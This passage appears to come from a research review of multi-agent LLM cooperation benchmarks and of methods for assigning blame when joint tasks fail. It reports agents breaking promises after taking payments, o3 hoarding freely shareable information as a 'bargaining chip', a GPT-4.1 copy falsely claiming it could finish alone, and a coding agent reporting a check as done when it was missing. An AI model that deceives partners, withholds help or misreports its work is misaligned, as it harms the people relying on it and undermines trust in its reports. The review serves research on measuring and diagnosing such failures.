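Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, designed a game, CT-Bench, in which we can count broken promises and calculate the best joint score. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner, giving up one chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and otherwise scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so each player can finish with ten chips, and the maximum joint score is 2 × (20 + 10 × 5) = 140.

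On the boards in the comparisons below, neither player can finish alone, because each needs two chips of the other's colour. The players promise to spend chips on some of each other's steps, but either can later refuse. A refusal saves a chip worth 5 points and may leave the partner unable to finish. If everything else has gone to plan, one refusal near the end changes the scores from 70 each to 75 for the player who refuses and 0 for the partner, so their combined score falls by 65 points.

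Most experiments used self-play, but GPT-4.1 also played Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen-3-30B, with 20 games in each order of play. The table shows the results of games without an enforceable contract.

| First player | Second player | Promises kept by first player | Promises kept by second player | Average joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 | 130 |
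| Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 | 134 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 | 8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 | 55 |

Haiku kept every promise it made, whereas Qwen kept 6% of its promises when it played first and none when it played second. As first player, Qwen accepted GPT-4.1's payments until it reached the goal and then stopped cooperating, so it averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. As second player, Qwen rejected trade offers and averaged only 8 points, and GPT-4.1 never reached the goal.

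Partner substitution, like the record, points to Qwen. Replacing Qwen with Haiku raises the average joint score from 31 to 132, while replacing GPT-4.1 with a second copy of Qwen lowers it to 12.

But the number of broken promises is a poor guide to the size of the loss. GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku, yet those pairs fell only about 8 points short of the maximum. GPT-4.1's reliability also depended on its partner. As first player, it kept 78% of its promises to Haiku and 27% of its promises to Qwen. It may have been responding to Qwen, which kept none of its own promises, so the Qwen games alone are not enough to judge GPT-4.1 unreliable. Testing this explanation would require the order of events in each game, because the totals don't show who refused first.

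A player's position on the board can also matter. Sometimes both squares next to the goal are the same colour, so one player controls the other's second-to-last step but may no longer need any help. In games between copies of the same model, players with this advantage refused to pay at those squares about 30% of the time. The record of such a game could make one copy look treacherous and the other trustworthy, even though they differed mainly in their positions on the board.

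### An unreliable agent or missing enforcement?

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract. Under a tile contract, they listed the squares each would pay for, and the game made those payments automatically. A points contract transferred some of a player's points to its partner at the end. Under a plain-language contract, the conversation itself served as the agreement, and a judge model decided which moves it covered. The table gives average joint scores over both orders of play.

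| Pair | No contract | Points contract | Plain-language contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 129 | 86 | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 31 | 21 | 61 | 107 |

The tile contract recovered most of what GPT-4.1 and Qwen had lost, but replacing Qwen with Haiku recovered even more. The contract's effect is therefore not enough to conclude that the rules were at fault rather than Qwen.

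We can compare the two repairs with the same arithmetic as for two agents. Replacing Qwen adds 100 points, introducing the tile contract adds 76, and doing both adds 89. The remainder is 89 − 100 − 76 = −87, so the repairs largely duplicate each other. The Shapley value assigns about 56 points to the choice of agent and 32 to the lack of a contract. The loss required both an agent that broke its promises and rules that allowed it to, so the success of one repair doesn't show that the other factor played no part. Which repair someone can make depends on whether they are choosing an agent or designing a marketplace.

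Fault is harder to assign because the prompts instructed every model to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. As first player, Qwen took its partner's payments and then refused to pay, which is consistent with that instruction and looks like selfishness. As second player, it rejected trades and finished with 8 points when 70 were available. This conflicts with the instruction and looks at least partly like incompetence.

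Contracts can also create new failures. With Haiku, which already kept its promises, the plain-language contract lowered the joint score by 46 points. Wyse and colleagues found a likely explanation in the reasoning of models playing with copies of themselves. When a player declined a further trade, it cited its existing contract 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% under tile contracts, even though the contracts usually didn't cover every step the players needed. Someone reading the transcript would identify the refused trade as the act that lowered the score, but adding contracts to the game made that refusal more likely.

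### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that have no conflict of interest. Ten copies of one model each hold different pieces of information, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory shows which agent has each piece. Sending a piece costs nothing and doesn't affect the sender's revenue, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

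The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate competence from cooperation. When software sends all the necessary requests, a low score suggests the agents are not answering them. When software answers every request, a low score suggests the agents are bad at asking for information or submitting finished tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total. The last column gives the percentage of the agents' private notes that mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first.

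| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 0.3 |

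Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in normal play, but for opposite reasons. Flash readily shared information when asked, but was poor at requesting it and at completing tasks. o3 was excellent at requesting information and submitting tasks, but in its notes it treated information as something to bargain with. It called one piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the game offered nothing to bargain for. When the researchers gave senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. When they explained the best procedure without offering a bonus, its output rose to 63, so part of the problem may have been how o3 interpreted the instruction to cooperate.

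Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini's failure as one of cooperation, but the evidence is weaker. It almost never mentioned withholding in its notes, and the bonus raised its output by only 20%. It also completed three times as many tasks in normal play as with automated requests, which is odd if its main fault was refusing to answer. When requests were automated, the agents still had to submit their own tasks. o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it had the information for, compared with 100% when answers were automated. The stream of automated requests may have distracted or overwhelmed it. Automating one side of an exchange can therefore change how an agent performs on the other.

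All ten agents were copies of one model, so the experiment divides the loss between asking and answering rather than between agents. With a pair of different models, researchers could automate each agent's requests and answers in turn, which would show whose part of the exchange had failed.

### Who relied on whom

A team can also score well while one member ignores the other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a measure of interdependence that records when one teammate's action makes another's possible. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects, which it makes true. Two actions are interdependent if

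effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action.

In Overcooked, for example, one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The handoff counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks haven't simply passed it back and forth.

The researchers tested four kinds of agent trained to work with unfamiliar partners in two kitchens, one where the players had to pass things to each other to finish and one where either player could make soup alone. With human partners, the correlation between the team's reward and its constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the first kitchen but only 0.19 in the second. Two kinds of agent both earned 120 in the second kitchen when playing with copies of themselves, but one averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and the other 1.8.

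The measure also shows who failed to respond. The agents ignored 70% to 98% of the openings that humans gave them in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and 37% to 41% where it was necessary.

It is less clear how much surplus the pair loses when the agent ignores these openings. Leaving an onion on the counter delays the soup when the players depend on each other, but otherwise the agent may do just as well by fetching its own. The measure also counts any onion placed within the partner's reach as an opening, even if the human only wanted to put it down. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence during training, the agents cooperated more but earned about the same task reward. The extra cooperation might make an agent a more pleasant teammate, but there is little sign that it recovered lost surplus.

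### Expectations, commitments and messages

Software projects are a more realistic test, because a misunderstanding between two programmers can break code that worked separately. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can exchange messages, but neither can see the other's changes. They succeed only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent given both features.

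The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at particular lines and reports it finished, but it is missing from the merged code |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

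These categories often suggest which agent to look at, such as the one that promised a missing check or the one that received a plan and ignored it. But assigning each run a single cause can hide a failure to which both agents contributed. In the missing-check example, the partner could not verify the claim, so better tools might have prevented the loss without changing either agent. The sample is also small, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

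A pair can appear to communicate well and still get a poor result. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Yet allowing agents to communicate did not significantly improve their overall success. They used messages to avoid editing the same lines, but often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines between them but never discussed the values their code would use.

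*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. It tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Fixed rules score the actions, while a language model scores the reasoning and classifies the messages. The table gives scores out of 100 for two reasoning models and for humans in the hardest games, which involve private information or hidden roles.

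| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| Humans | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The reasoning models worked out good strategies but communicated them poorly, which wouldn't be visible from a score for actions alone. This finding helps locate a weakness to repair, but it doesn't show how much the weakness reduced the surplus, since GPT-5 pro still scored slightly higher than humans for its actions. Xie and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind its choice, and that judge models have their own biases. They found similar patterns with other judges, which makes the result more credible but doesn't rule out biases that the judges share.

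Messages can mislead a reader who doesn't know the payoffs. In a sample negotiation from CT-Bench, one copy of GPT-4.1 told another that it could reach the goal alone and would walk away unless it got better terms. The other copy agreed that it could, but in fact neither player could finish that board without help. If the talks had collapsed, a reader who trusted the conversation would have concluded that the first copy lost nothing by leaving.

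### Naming the agent and the step

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours choosing the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels and settled these cases by discussion.

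The best automatic method for identifying the agent at fault agreed with the experts in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for guessing. A different method was best at identifying the step at fault, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With only two agents, guessing would be right half the time, so the 53.5% result is little evidence of how well such methods would work on pairs.

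Combining judgments across many failures gave more useful results. In one team of specialised agents, every automatic method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures, even though the methods frequently misjudged individual cases.

A better judge would still depend on how the labels define a decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If there are several such mistakes, they choose the earliest. This avoids blaming an agent merely because the error became visible in its work. For example, if a coordinator asks for a figure from the wrong year and a browsing agent finds it, the wrong number first appears in the browsing agent's message, but the coordinator's request caused the error.

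The problem with their definition is that it also requires correcting later actions. Suppose A misreads a date at step 3 and B independently uses the wrong currency at step 7, and either mistake is enough to ruin the answer. Correcting A's mistake and everything after it produces a success, so this definition makes A responsible for the whole failure. Correcting either agent while the other's policy stayed fixed would leave the answer wrong, so both unilateral gains would be zero. The Shapley value would give each agent half of the loss.

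Another way to get reliable labels is to create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Each began as a successful run, had an error inserted, and was kept only if it then failed, which shows that the error mattered. Because every run succeeded before the change, the dataset offers little evidence about failures that need two independent mistakes, or about losses that no single correction could repair.

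To check which step caused a natural failure, one can correct the suspected step and rerun the interaction from there, as *DoVer* (2026) does. A rerun is much stronger evidence than asking a judge to imagine one, given how badly judges overestimated the results of removing agents from teams. The rerun should leave the partner free to respond but shouldn't correct its later mistakes. If the result is still bad, the suspected step may have been harmless, or it may have been one of several mistakes that all needed correcting.

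Some losses can't be traced to a mistaken step. In *Mind or Message?*, for example, most deals missed an outcome that both sides wanted because neither side asked a question that either could have asked at almost any point. Attributing the loss to the first missed opportunity would blame whoever spoke first, and attributing it to the last would blame whoever accepted the deal, so we would learn nothing about the agents from either rule.

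### Measuring traits directly

Researchers could test agents beforehand for the traits that cause faults, instead of looking for faults in each interaction. The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes this as an alternative to scoring agents in simulated dilemmas. It suggests testing, among other things, whether an agent keeps commitments at a cost to itself, predicts how others will respond, shares or protects private information, and looks for changes that would benefit both sides. It separates capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent might be able to deceive its partner but rarely do so.

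The foundation argues that outcomes in simulations are hard to interpret. Simple games may resemble examples from a model's training data and be poor evidence about realistic situations. In complex games, a failure to cooperate is hard to distinguish from poor reasoning. A model may even cooperate because it is too weak a strategist to notice that it could gain by defecting. Its cooperation would then give false reassurance about a more capable successor. Testing one trait at a time lets researchers use many tasks and check whether the result depends on the wording.

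A trait is useful for attribution only if it predicts joint outcomes. The foundation accepts that an incomplete or badly defined list of traits could undermine the analysis, and that researchers would still need simulations to check its predictions. It also notes that an agent may show a trait in one group but not another.

CT-Bench results illustrate both problems. GPT-4.1 kept between 27% and 79% of its promises, depending on its partner and the order of play, so no single percentage describes its trustworthiness. Pairs of GPT-4.1 and Haiku also came close to the maximum joint score, even though GPT-4.1 broke about a quarter of its promises to Haiku. A convincing test would measure promise-keeping with one set of partners, use it to predict joint scores with another, and check whether the prediction was more accurate than one based on the agents' earlier joint scores alone.
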